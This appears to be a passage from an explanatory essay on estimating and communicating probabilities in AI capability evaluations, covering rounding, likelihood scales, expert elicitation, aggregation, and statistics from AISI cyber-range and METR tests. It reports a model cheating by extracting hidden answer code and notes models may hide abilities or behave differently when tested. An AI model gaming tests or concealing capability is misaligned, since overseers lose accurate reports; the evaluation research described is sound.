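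Lewis thinks ordinary forecasters lose accuracy too, but too little for the tests to detect. A rough calculation is consistent with this. Rounding a calibrated forecast raises its expected Brier penalty by the square of the change. If forecasts are spread evenly, rounding to the nearest 10% adds 0.1²/12 on average, or about 0.0008. The average score for all participants was 0.153, so the loss would be about half of one per cent of that score even if every digit were informative. Lewis also points out that going from percentages to tenths discards half the information. This is true if information is measured by counting digits, but the second digit is far less useful to the reader than the first.

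He goes too far in arguing that rounding can't improve forecasts that contain some information. Friedman and colleagues looked separately at forecasts between 0% and 14%, which include the evaluator's 8%. Replacing these with the midpoint made the average Brier score 3.4% worse across all participants, but made the median 0.5% better. With a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, both improved. Rounding can improve scores when forecasters are overconfident. If events that a forecaster puts at 0% happen 5% of the time, the average Brier penalty is 0.05, and changing the forecasts to 7% lowers it to 0.048. Changing them to 5% would lower it further, but that requires a record long enough to reveal the error. Rounding forecasts in this range reduced superforecasters' accuracy by 32.2% at the median.

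In an earlier version of the paper, Friedman and colleagues estimated how many bins each person could use before finer distinctions stopped producing a detectable gain. The average superforecaster could use 11.3 bins, each about 9 points wide. People who answered more questions, received an hour of training or worked in groups could use more. Education, numeracy and tests of reasoning made no detectable difference once the analysis accounted for accuracy. These findings fit what Mellers (2015) concluded in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". The bin counts are probably too low, because a longer forecasting record makes smaller gains detectable.

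The tournament differs from the evaluation of AI systems in several ways. Its participants were volunteers who made their forecasts an average of 76 days before a question closed. They also predicted future events, whereas an evaluator often has to judge what a model can do now. Friedman and colleagues expect people to make finer distinctions about the present than about the future, but they had no data to test this.

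### Can extra digits mislead?

The usual objection to "12%" is that listeners will take it as a sign of careful work. People normally give exact figures when they have the knowledge to support them, so listeners may trust a guess of "12%" more than an expert's "about 10%". Lewis would keep the 12% and state its resilience, so that listeners don't have to infer the quality of the evidence from the number of digits.

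This works only if the two parts stay together. A journalist or a senior official may repeat the 12% and drop the rest, and how readers respond to precision has to be tested by experiment. The number of digits in a forecast is also a poor guide to the forecaster's skill. *Superforecasting* reports that people who used single percentage points were more accurate than those who used multiples of five or ten, but according to Econlib, this pattern could easily reverse if it became widely known, presumably because anyone can add digits. Friedman and colleagues found that, after accounting for accuracy and other factors, giving finer forecasts did not predict an ability to distinguish more levels of probability.

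Keeping the digits matters most when someone will use the number in a calculation. Lewis notes that rounding a famine risk from 12% to 10% lowers every later estimate that depends on it by one sixth. Rounding to the nearest 10% is worse for small probabilities, because it turns 4% into 0%. If a model that meets the threshold would cause a loss of 100 units and safeguards cost 1 unit, the break-even probability is 1%. A developer should then add safeguards at 4% but would omit them at 0%. An evaluator who wants to avoid false precision can write "about 4%" instead of rounding. Changing 8.3% to 8% makes almost no difference unless the break-even probability lies between them.

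Lewis accepts that some estimates don't need this much care. For example, someone going into town doesn't need to say that they will be back in 13 minutes and that another hour's thought would shift the estimate by 3 minutes.

### Likelihood and confidence scales

Two institutions already report how likely something is separately from how good the evidence is, mostly in words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, has a likelihood scale on which "very likely" means at least 90%. Its separate confidence scale has five levels, from very low to very high, based on the quality and amount of evidence and how much experts agree. The US intelligence agencies' standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), has seven bands of likelihood, and analysts express confidence in their judgments separately.

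The two likelihood scales give different meanings to the same words.

| Probability | IPCC term | ICD 203 term |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | very unlikely (0–10%) | almost no chance (1–5%) |
| 8% | very unlikely (0–10%) | very unlikely (5–20%) |
| 15% | unlikely (0–33%) | very unlikely (5–20%) |
| 40% | about as likely as not (33–66%) | unlikely (20–45%) |

Fixed definitions are still better than none. In 1951 US intelligence analysts agreed to call a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, who led the work, asked what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, according to a passage from *Superforecasting* quoted by Econlib.

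Even with agreed definitions, a band can be too wide to show whether a forecast is above or below the break-even probability. An evaluator who estimates 8% would write "very unlikely" on the ICD 203 scale, and a developer who took the midpoint of that band would act on 12.5%. If safeguards cost 2 units in the running example, the break-even probability is 10%, so the developer would add safeguards that the evaluator's estimate doesn't support. On the IPCC scale, "very unlikely" includes probabilities above and below the original 5% break-even probability.

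The IPCC's confidence scale combines different reasons for doubt. A few studies that agree and many studies that conflict can both lead to medium confidence, although further research is more likely to resolve the doubt in the first case. IPCC authors generally assign a likelihood only when their confidence is high, so when there is little evidence, readers may get "low confidence" and no probability. A developer deciding on safeguards would then have to estimate the probability themselves.

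ICD 203 doesn't allow analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood term in the same sentence, because the two ideas should be kept separate. Friedman and colleagues say that in practice many analysts confuse them or use one in place of the other. Their example is the 2017 US assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election, which listed fourteen likelihood terms but used none of them in its key judgments. The CIA and FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". Readers couldn't tell whether the National Security Agency thought the claim was less probable, or thought it was just as probable but based on weaker evidence.

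An AI evaluator who reported "moderate confidence that the model does not meet the threshold" would create the same problem. The evaluator could put the probability that the model meets the threshold at 8% and expect it to change little, or at 30% with important tests still to run. If safeguards cost 3 units, the break-even probability is 15%, so the developer should omit them at 8% and add them at 30%.

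## Collecting and combining probabilities from several experts

A developer who doubts one evaluator's 8% can ask more people. Expert elicitation is a structured way to get probabilities from people with relevant knowledge, and organisations use it when nobody can run the experiment that would settle the question. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years for a 1990 safety study of five US nuclear plants. In the traditional Delphi method, experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of each other's reasons, and answer again. The organiser then has to make one decision using several numbers, and often several ranges.

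### The IDEA protocol

Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, use a variant of Delphi called IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps.

1. Investigate. Each expert reads the same background material and makes private estimates, with written reasons.
2. Discuss. The organisers summarise the estimates, and the experts talk through the points on which they differ most.
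3. Estimate. Each expert makes a second private estimate. Nobody has to change their mind or agree with the group.
4. Aggregate. The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

For each quantity, the experts give the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then their best guess, and finally their confidence, from 50% to 100%, that their range could capture the true value. The format is meant to reduce overconfidence, presumably because people who name a best guess first tend to stay close to it.

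Since experts choose their own level of confidence, their ranges can't be compared directly. Suppose one expert gives a range of 2% to 20%, with a best guess of 8% and 60% confidence, and the organiser wants a 90% range. Multiplying each bound's distance from the best guess by 90/60 gives −1% to 26%, but a probability can't be negative. Murray and colleagues avoid this by fitting a Beta distribution, which can't go below 0% or above 100%, to each expert's answers.

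"Best guess" is also ambiguous. In their later work on cyberattacks, the SaferAI researchers note that experts tend to report the mode of their beliefs (the value they find most likely), while a decision about a single event depends on the mean. If an expert's beliefs about a success rate follow a Beta(2,8) distribution, the mode is 12.5% and the mean is 20%. If the expert held this belief about each of three independent steps in an attack, multiplying the modes would give 0.2% and multiplying the means would give 0.8%. An organiser who used only the best guesses would understate the risk by a factor of four.

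### What the true value is

The fourth question is clear when the quantity is a date or a task length, because somebody will eventually observe the true value. It doesn't work for a yes-or-no event such as "this model meets the threshold". The outcome will be either 0% or 100%, so an expert who gave 2% to 20% would have to answer that the range is certain to miss it.

Murray and colleagues instead ask experts about rates. An attacker's chance of success varies from one attempt to the next, and the experts estimate the average over all attempts. An expert's range should describe uncertainty about that average, not the variation between attempts. An expert who is certain that half of all attempts have a 10% chance of success and the other half a 50% chance should therefore answer "30% to 30%".

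An average success rate can have a true value between 0% and 100%, but nobody is likely to observe it, because it depends on assumptions about the attackers, their targets and the AI system they use. Lorenz and Fritz point out that the outcome of any actual attack is compatible with a wide range of underlying rates.

An organiser with a yes-or-no question about one model has two reasonable options. They can ask about a rate, such as the share of models with these test results that would meet the threshold, and use the mean of each expert's distribution as that expert's probability for this model. Or they can ask for a single probability and then ask how much it would change after more testing. Asking the experts the four IDEA questions directly would produce ranges that could represent anything from sampling error to a forecast of their own later views.

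### Two groups in one workshop

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried IDEA in a two-hour online workshop. They asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to succeed at creating malware, one step of an attack, with help from an AI model. The experts judged the model's ability from Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles with a record of how long the fastest human team took on each. They considered five of these puzzles, assuming each time that the puzzle was the hardest the model could solve. The organisers told them that the chance of success without AI was 25%.

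Eleven of the 20 people invited accepted, and the estimates for the three hardest puzzles come from only five experts in two discussion groups. These five gave single percentages rather than ranges, and the table shows the average of their second estimates.

| Fastest human solution of the hardest puzzle | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 26% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
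| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

Group A thought that many criminal groups have limited skills, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that real operations involve many connected problems, so a model that is good at isolated puzzles would not help them much. Both groups had the same information but disagreed about what it showed. Murray and colleagues suggest that the greatest uncertainty about AI risk may come from not knowing which measurements matter, rather than from a lack of measurements.

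Discussion brought estimates closer within each group but not between the groups. For the fourth puzzle, group A's estimates ranged from 40% to 60% before discussion and from 55% to 60% after it, while group B's moved from 32% and 35% to 33% each. The gap between the two groups' averages grew from 18 to 25 percentage points. An organiser who had run only one of these groups would have seen close agreement and might have taken it as evidence that the answer was reliable.

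The experts also asked how well defended the target was, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or only once. Some of the spread in their estimates therefore came from different readings of the question, which a more detailed scenario could prevent. A few participants said that seeing the puzzles in order of difficulty had nudged them to raise their estimate each time.

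### Nine experts and fifty estimates

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used the full set of four questions. They built nine risk models, each of which multiplies the number of attackers by their attempts per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage it does. For one of these models, they approached 43 experts, and nine took part. Each expert estimated the model's ten uncertain quantities at five levels of AI ability, giving ranges and reasons for all 50 estimates, and then revised them after a discussion. This took weeks or months, so the researchers had a language model playing five expert roles make the estimates for the other eight risk models.

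They then checked whether the human experts gave wider ranges when they were further from the group. If everyone has the same information, a person who finds that their colleagues disagree has some reason to be less sure. For each expert, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between the width of the range and the distance of the best guess from the group's mean. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38, so some experts hardly adjusted their ranges. The correlations don't show who was accurate, because an expert who knew more could be right to give a narrow range far from the group's mean, and the whole group could be wrong.

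The written answers revealed some probable slips. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the value without AI, and another gave the same answer at all five levels of ability. The experts differed much more on quantities such as the number of attackers than on probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability can't exceed 100%.

To check how closely reviewers read such estimates, the SaferAI team replaced three of the twelve probabilities in one risk model with false figures and matching reasons. They warned the reviewer that some values might be false, and he objected to all three. For one step, the original best guess was 50% (range 20% to 90%) and the false one was 85% (range 60% to 95%). He proposed 60% (range 40% to 80%). The false best guesses differed from the originals by 20 to 65 percentage points, so the test gives little evidence of whether he would have noticed an error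 of 5 points.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact results for decisions at this stage. They publish the results so that other experts can see which number they disagree with.

### Language models as panellists

Lorenz and Fritz replace the whole panel with language models. One model plays five experts with different backgrounds, another instance acts as mediator and summarises their reasons, and the "experts" then revise their estimates. When they repeated the Cybench workshop with this method, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 differed from human group A by an average of 5 percentage points, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 by 12.8. By their calculation, the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6 points. A model whose estimates are close to group A's therefore disagrees with group B's, so its agreement with people is weak evidence of accuracy.

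The simulated experts' disagreement is a poor guide to uncertainty. In a repeat of the ransomware study, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.5 after mediation, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points and then 4.4. Five personas on one model are therefore more like one expert consulted five times than five experts. Lorenz and Fritz recommend using the first-round spread and the differences between models as signs of uncertainty, instead of the final spread.

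Lorenz and Fritz's method makes misunderstandings easier to find. One of their questions was about the size of a ransom payment. Its background gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and a typical payment of $550,000 from those who do. Four of the five personas in each panel wrongly started from the product of the two figures, $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake by reading the models' reasoning, reworded the question and ran it again. GPT-5.1's estimates were then within 6% of the human median. Human experts can misread a question in the same way, but it is rarely practical to reconvene them.

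### Three ways to combine 1%, 10% and 50%

Suppose three experts give the model in the running example a 1%, 10% and 50% probability of meeting the threshold. The organiser could take the mean or median of these probabilities, or the geometric mean of the corresponding odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so here they are 1/99, 1/9 and 1. Their geometric mean is the cube root of their product, about 0.104, which corresponds to a probability of 9.4%.

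| Rule | Combined probability | Combined probability if the lowest expert says 0.001% | Choice if safeguards cost 3 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20.3% | 20.0% | add them |
| Median | 10% | 10% | omit them |
| Geometric mean of odds | 9.4% | 1.0% | omit them |

With safeguards at 3 units, the break-even probability is 15%, so the rule for combining the estimates determines whether the safeguards are worthwhile. A developer who saw the estimates first could pick the rule that gave the answer they wanted. The organiser can prevent this by announcing the rule before anyone gives a number.

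The mean suits an organiser who thinks each expert is equally likely to have the right analysis, since it weights their three probabilities just as the evaluator weighted 2% and 20% to get 8%. The geometric mean of odds suits a panel that will receive more evidence. For example, all three experts might consider a test result ten times as likely if the model meets the threshold as if it does not. The geometric mean then gives 51% whether the organiser combines the estimates before or after the update, while the mean gives 72% if the estimates are combined first and 51% if they are updated first. However, one extremely confident expert can dominate the geometric mean, and an expert who says 0% forces the result to 0%.

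Extreme answers have little effect on the median, but medians for related events can be inconsistent with each other. If three experts held the views in the earlier three-candidate example, each giving a different candidate 80% and the other two 10% each, the medians would add up to 30% and the means to 100%.

Averaging experts' probabilities cannot replace sharing their evidence. Suppose two experts start at 10%, and each sees a different, independent test result that raises their probability to 25%. Every averaging rule gives 25%. But each result tripled the odds, from 1/9 to 1/3, so a person who knew both would have odds of 1 and a probability of 50%. Experts can discover this if they share what they have seen, as they do in IDEA's discussion. When they interpret the same evidence differently, as in the Cybench workshop, discussion may not reduce their disagreement.

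### Disagreement is not one person's uncertainty

A range of "1% to 50%" could describe these three experts, each of whom may be quite sure of their own estimate. It could also describe a panel whose members all say 20% but think further testing might move their estimates anywhere from 1% to 50%. The panel needs those tests, while the three experts may need to debate what existing tests show.

Averaging the ends of the experts' ranges can hide their disagreement. If three experts give 0.5–2%, 8–12% and 45–55%, the average range is about 18–23%, which looks precise but overlaps none of their ranges.

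Murray and colleagues preserve the disagreement between experts with a simulation that repeatedly picks one expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's distributions, and calculates the risk. Keeping each expert's answers together matters when the quantities are multiplied. Suppose one expert puts both steps of an attack at 20% and another puts both at 80%. Their answers imply that the attack has a 4% and a 64% chance of success, respectively, for an average of 34%. Averaging each step before multiplying gives 50% × 50% = 25%, which is too low because it combines one expert's low estimate for the first step with the other's high estimate for the second.

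A median alone does not show any of this. A panel that gives 1%, 10% and 50% has the same median as one that gives 9%, 10% and 11%, but if each expert is equally likely to be right, the expected losses without safeguards are 4.1 units for the first panel and 2 for the second. For the hardest Cybench puzzle, the five experts said 38%, 38%, 70%, 70% and 75%. The median of 70% leaves out group B's view, and the mean of 58% is more than 11 points from any expert's estimate. In the nine-expert study, the combined distribution of total risk was so lopsided that its mean lay above the middle half of the values, so a reader who saw only the median would have badly underestimated the expected damage.

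### How ranges grow in a chain

Risk models usually multiply several uncertain numbers. Suppose an attack needs three steps, and an expert gives a range for each step's success rate, assuming the earlier steps have succeeded.

| | Lowest | Midpoint | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Step 2 | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Step 3 | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| All three | 0.6% | 6% | 21% |

The top of each step's range is between 2.3 and 5 times the bottom, but for the whole attack it is 35 times the bottom. The bounds of 0.6% and 21% are correct if every step's rate is inside its range, however the three rates are related. They are extreme, because they require all three rates to be at their lowest or all three at their highest. If the ranges are 90% intervals and the experts' errors are independent, the chance that all three ranges contain their step's true rate is 0.9³, or 73%.

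A simulation gives a narrower range by assuming more. If every value within a range is equally likely and the three rates are independent, the mean is 6% and a 90% interval runs from about 2% to 13%. Much of the narrowing comes from assuming independence. If the rates instead rise and fall together, so that all three are always at the same point in their ranges, the interval widens to between 0.8% and 19%, and the mean rises to 7.6%. With a break-even probability of 7%, a precaution against the attack would be worth taking in the second case but not in the first.

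AI estimates are likely to move together. Murray and colleagues note that all their figures depend on tests having brought out a model's full ability. If the tests missed part of it, or the model hid it, the estimate for every step would be too low. They expect this uncertainty to outweigh all the others once it is added to the calculation, but they leave it out for now. For simplicity, they also ignore some other links, such as a higher chance of success attracting more attackers.

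They accepted that imprecise probability represents ranges cleanly, but rejected it partly because the calculations can be demanding. That is a fair objection for a large network of causes, but calculating the bounds for a simple chain takes two multiplications. An organiser could print these bounds beside the simulation to show how much the added assumptions have narrowed the result.

The engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell sorted such choices into six levels in *Uncertainties in Risk Analysis* (1996), which Murray and colleagues cite to support asking for ranges. The last column applies her levels to the three-step attack.

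| Level | What the analyst gives | For the three-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The hazard exists | All three steps could succeed |
| 1 | The worst case | The attack succeeds |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound | 21% |
| 3 | A best estimate | 6% |
| 4 | Probabilities of the outcomes, with all uncertainty averaged in | 6%, or 7.6% if the rates move together |
| 5 | Several sets of probabilities, to show the uncertainty behind level 4 | 6%, with a 90% interval from 2% to 13% |

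A carefully made single-number report belongs at level 4, or at level 5 if it also states how firm the number is. A bare range such as "0.6% to 21%" adds a lower bound to level 2 but lacks the average needed for level 4. The lower levels are sometimes enough. If a precaution is worth taking only above 25%, an upper bound of 21% shows that it isn't worth taking, and the developer doesn't need more of the panel's time.

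### Checking the panel against outcomes

Nobody can check these panels' main estimates directly, so researchers test the method on questions with known answers. Lorenz and Fritz hid one AI system's published score on a set of security tasks and had their simulated experts estimate it from the scores of other systems. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true scores on three benchmarks, and the average error was about 5 percentage points. Guessing the other systems' average score gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

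The ranges did much worse, containing the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The simulated experts had given "plausible" ranges rather than intervals with a fixed probability, so there was no exact coverage rate to compare these figures with. Still, a reader who treated the ranges as nearly certain to contain the true score would have been wrong at least one time in five. A panel's best guesses can therefore be accurate even when its ranges are far too narrow, so checking the best guesses doesn't show whether the ranges are reliable.

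Human experts could take a similar test by giving 90% intervals for benchmark scores soon to be published, with the interval score used to discourage overly wide intervals. Twenty questions would be enough to expose serious overconfidence. If the questions were independent, a well-calibrated expert would capture 16 or fewer of the 20 answers about 13% of the time, but 12 or fewer only about once in 2,400 tests. However, scores on different AI benchmarks tend to rise together, so an expert who misjudged the general pace of progress could miss many answers at once, and twenty such questions would provide less evidence than twenty independent ones.

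An expert who gives good intervals for benchmark scores may still not know what the scores mean for real attacks, which is what the two Cybench groups disagreed about. As a more direct test, Murray and colleagues propose publishing predictions before experiments that compare how well people perform a task with and without AI. Such an experiment measures a rate, so it could show whether group A or group B interpreted the puzzles better, at least for tasks that researchers can safely run.

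## Turning evaluation results into a probability

The two Cybench groups disagreed about how to turn test results into a probability, which every evaluator has to do. Tests produce counts, such as 3 successes in 10 runs, but a developer needs to know how likely it is that the model meets a capability threshold. Getting from one to the other takes statistics and also judgements about the tests and the model. Those judgements can change the final probability far more than extra runs would.

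### Four steps from test runs to the threshold

The evaluator first estimates how often the model succeeds on the chosen tasks under the test conditions. They must then decide whether the tasks represent the ability the threshold describes, whether the testers drew out the model's full ability, and whether the model behaved in testing as it would in use.

| Step | What could go wrong | Does a statistical interval cover it? |
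|---|---|---|
| From the runs to a success rate on these tasks | Luck in a small number of runs | Yes |
| From these tasks to the ability in the threshold | Too few tasks, or tasks unlike the real activity | Only for more tasks of the same kind |
| From test performance to full ability | Poor instructions, weak tools, too small a budget | No |
| From behaviour in testing to behaviour in use | The model recognises the test and acts differently | No |

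*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, an announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), helps with part of the second step by distinguishing two kinds of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Suppose a model always solves 20 of a test's 50 tasks and never solves the other 30. Every run scores 40%, so its benchmark accuracy is known. But if the 50 tasks are a random sample from a larger pool, the exact 95% interval for the success rate on that pool runs from 26% to 55%, and repeating the same tasks won't narrow it. Even generalized accuracy covers only similar tasks, so testing a model on more isolated security puzzles can't show how it would cope with a defended network.

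The third step depends on elicitation, meaning improving the instructions, tools and settings until the model performs as well as it can. Poor elicitation can make a model look much weaker than it is, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the UK, the US and the EU. Testers can also make a model look stronger than it is if they refine their instructions on the same tasks they later report results on. As a rule of thumb, the guidance suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for refinement and keeping 20–30% for the final result.

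That protection makes the estimate less precise. If a model solves 40 of 100 tasks, the exact 95% interval runs from 30% to 50%. If the evaluator holds back 25 tasks and the model solves 10 of them, the interval runs from 21% to 61%. The evaluator accepts more uncertainty at the first step to reduce the error at the third.

The fourth step is the hardest to check because a model may behave differently when something in the task suggests a test. The International Network advises evaluators to report when a model expresses awareness of being tested, but adds that a model may be aware without expressing it. Repeating the task won't help if every run contains the same clues.

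### No successes in thirty runs

Suppose a model fails all 30 runs of a task chosen to represent a dangerous ability. If its success rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of 30 failures is (1 − p)^30. This equals 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%.

That is the one-sided 95% upper bound. At any higher success rate, the chance of 30 failures would be below 5%.

An evaluator who initially treats all success rates as equally likely can also calculate a probability for the next run. In the notation of the urn example, they start from Beta(1,1), and 30 failures change it to Beta(1,31). The mean of this distribution is 1/32, so the evaluator gives the next run about a 3.1% chance of success.

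A developer who expects many people to try the task may care more about the next 100 runs. After n failures, this evaluator's probability that the next run also fails is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The chance of 100 more failures is therefore

31/32 × 32/33 × … × 130/131 = 31/131 = 24%,

because all the numbers in between cancel. The chance of at least one success is 76%. Treating 3.1% as the model's definite success rate would give 1 − (31/32)^100, or 96%. This is too high because each further failure should lower the evaluator's estimate of the rate, and a fixed 3.1% doesn't allow for that. The spread matters here for the same reason it mattered for two models that shared the same unknown.

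The 76% also depends heavily on the starting assumption. Another evaluator might begin with a 50% probability that the model can't do the task at all, and spread the other 50% evenly over all success rates. The same 30 failures would raise the probability that the model can't do the task to 31/32, or 97%, and the chance of any success in the next 100 runs would be 2.4%. The 9.5% bound doesn't depend on either starting assumption, but it also doesn't give the probability of a future success.

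All these figures assume independent runs. If the evaluator made three attempts at each of ten tasks, and the model always gets the same result when it repeats a task, the 30 failures provide only as much evidence as 10 independent ones. The upper bound then rises from 9.5% to 26%.

### From thirty failures to a probability of meeting the threshold

The 9.5% is a limit on a success rate, and the other percentages are forecasts for further runs of the same task in the same conditions. None of them is the probability that the model has a dangerous capability, because a model could have no chance of success in those conditions and still meet the threshold when a skilled user gives it better tools.

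To reach the threshold, the evaluator needs to know how likely 30 failures would be if the model met it. One set of assumptions leads to the figures in the running example:

- Before testing, the evaluator thinks the model is 20% likely to meet the threshold.
- There is a 29% chance that the tests will miss the ability, through poor elicitation or because the model hides it. Any model would then fail every run.
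- If the tests work, a model that meets the threshold succeeds in one run in twelve, and a model that doesn't meet it never succeeds.

If the tests worked, a model that met the threshold would still have a (11/12)^30, or 7.4%, chance of failing all 30 runs. Its probability of meeting the threshold falls from 20% to

(0.2 × 0.074) / (0.2 × 0.074 + 0.8) = 1.8%.

If the tests cannot detect the ability, the failures are not evidence against it, and the probability that the model has it stays at 20%. The failures also raise the probability that the tests cannot detect the ability from 29% to about 33%. The weighted average across the cases where the tests can and cannot detect it is 8%, and about 85% of that comes from the case where they cannot.

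| Change to the example | Probability of meeting the threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| 300 failures instead of 30 | 7% |
| 10% chance that the tests miss the ability, instead of 29% | 4% |
| 10% probability before testing, instead of 20% | 4% |
| 40% probability before testing, instead of 20% | 19% |

If the break-even probability is 5%, the developer should add safeguards whether the model has failed 30 runs or 300. More failed runs couldn't change that decision, but good evidence that the testers had drawn out the model's ability could.

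An evaluator who can't justify any particular starting probability between 10% and 40% ends up with a range of 4% to 19% after the tests. Defenders of imprecise probability have this kind of range in mind. It comes from doubt about the starting probability, so presenting it as a confidence interval would be a mistake.

### Three completions, then six

A success is easier to interpret than a failure, which may only reflect poor elicitation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model finished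 it in 6 of 10 attempts.

The exact 95% interval for the success rate is 6.7% to 65.2% for 3 of 10 and 26.2% to 87.8% for 6 of 10. Two versions can differ in success rate even when their intervals overlap, as these do between 26% and 65%. If both versions had the same success rate and together succeeded in nine of twenty attempts, the newer one would be at least three successes ahead about 18% of the time. An evaluator who starts with all success rates equally likely for each version should be about 90% sure that the newer one is better. The newer version also completed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier version never finished it, which is further evidence that the newer one is better.

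The probability inferred from the counts depends on how the threshold is worded. If a model meets the threshold by completing this simulation at least once, 3 successes are enough and the interval for the success rate doesn't matter. If it has to succeed in more than half of its attempts, the same evaluator should give the earlier version an 11% probability of meeting the threshold and the newer one 73%.

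Counting only completed attacks also discards information. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished "The Last Ones" but completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, compared with 22 for the first version of Mythos Preview. An evaluator who counted only completions would have had less warning that a slightly stronger model might finish.

The exact intervals apply only to AISI's test conditions. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, so a higher limit might have raised its success rate. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

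The failure at "Cooling Tower" is just as hard to interpret. AISI designed that simulation to test attacks on industrial control equipment, but the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part. Its failure therefore revealed little about its ability to attack that equipment.

### A harder network

AISI addressed some of these problems with Zero Energy, a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 73.5% to 100%.

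Engadget also reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve the test. A statistical interval for earlier models' results would not have corrected that forecast, because the new models showed a different ability. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the new models designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier simulated networks.

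All twelve attempts succeeded, so there is little doubt about the success rate in this test, but it is less clear what the test measured. A configuration error let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer computers. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' security features because it didn't work well in the simulation, and no human defenders were watching. Each of these could make the rate higher than it would be against a similar real network. The models also ran without their cyber safeguards, which is appropriate for measuring ability but doesn't show what the public versions would do.

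Other considerations support a higher probability. AISI thinks that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, warned against concluding that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. An evaluator therefore needs to decide which real networks the threshold concerns before lowering the 73.5% to allow for an artificial test.

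### One model, three time horizons

Sometimes evaluators disagree about what counts as a success. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

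| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

Neither interval contains all three estimates. The first excludes 71 hours, and the second excludes 11.3 hours despite its enormous width.

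More data wouldn't settle how to count runs in which a model cheats. In an invented example of 40 runs, a model succeeds honestly in 10, cheats in 10 and fails in 20. Its success rate is 25% if cheating counts as failure, 33% if the evaluator drops those runs, and 50% if cheating counts as success. With 4,000 runs in the same proportions, each rate would have a narrow interval, but the three rates would still differ by the same amounts.

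The evaluator wants to know how often the model would have succeeded without cheating, but that result is missing for the runs in which it cheated. The success rate for these 40 runs must lie between 25%, if the model would have failed all the runs in which it cheated, and 50%, if it would have solved them all. Like the limits in Ellsberg's urn, these come from counting. A narrower range requires evidence about the missing results, perhaps from repeating the tasks after closing the loopholes.

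Cheating can also be relevant to whether a model meets the threshold. If the threshold concerns hacking, a model that finds hidden source code may have demonstrated some of that ability, even though it did not do the task as set.

METR didn't regard any of its three estimates as a robust measurement. It still judged that the model did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That judgement may be sound, but the table doesn't show how uncertain it is. A reader who needed a probability would have to ask METR how much confidence it placed in this other evidence.

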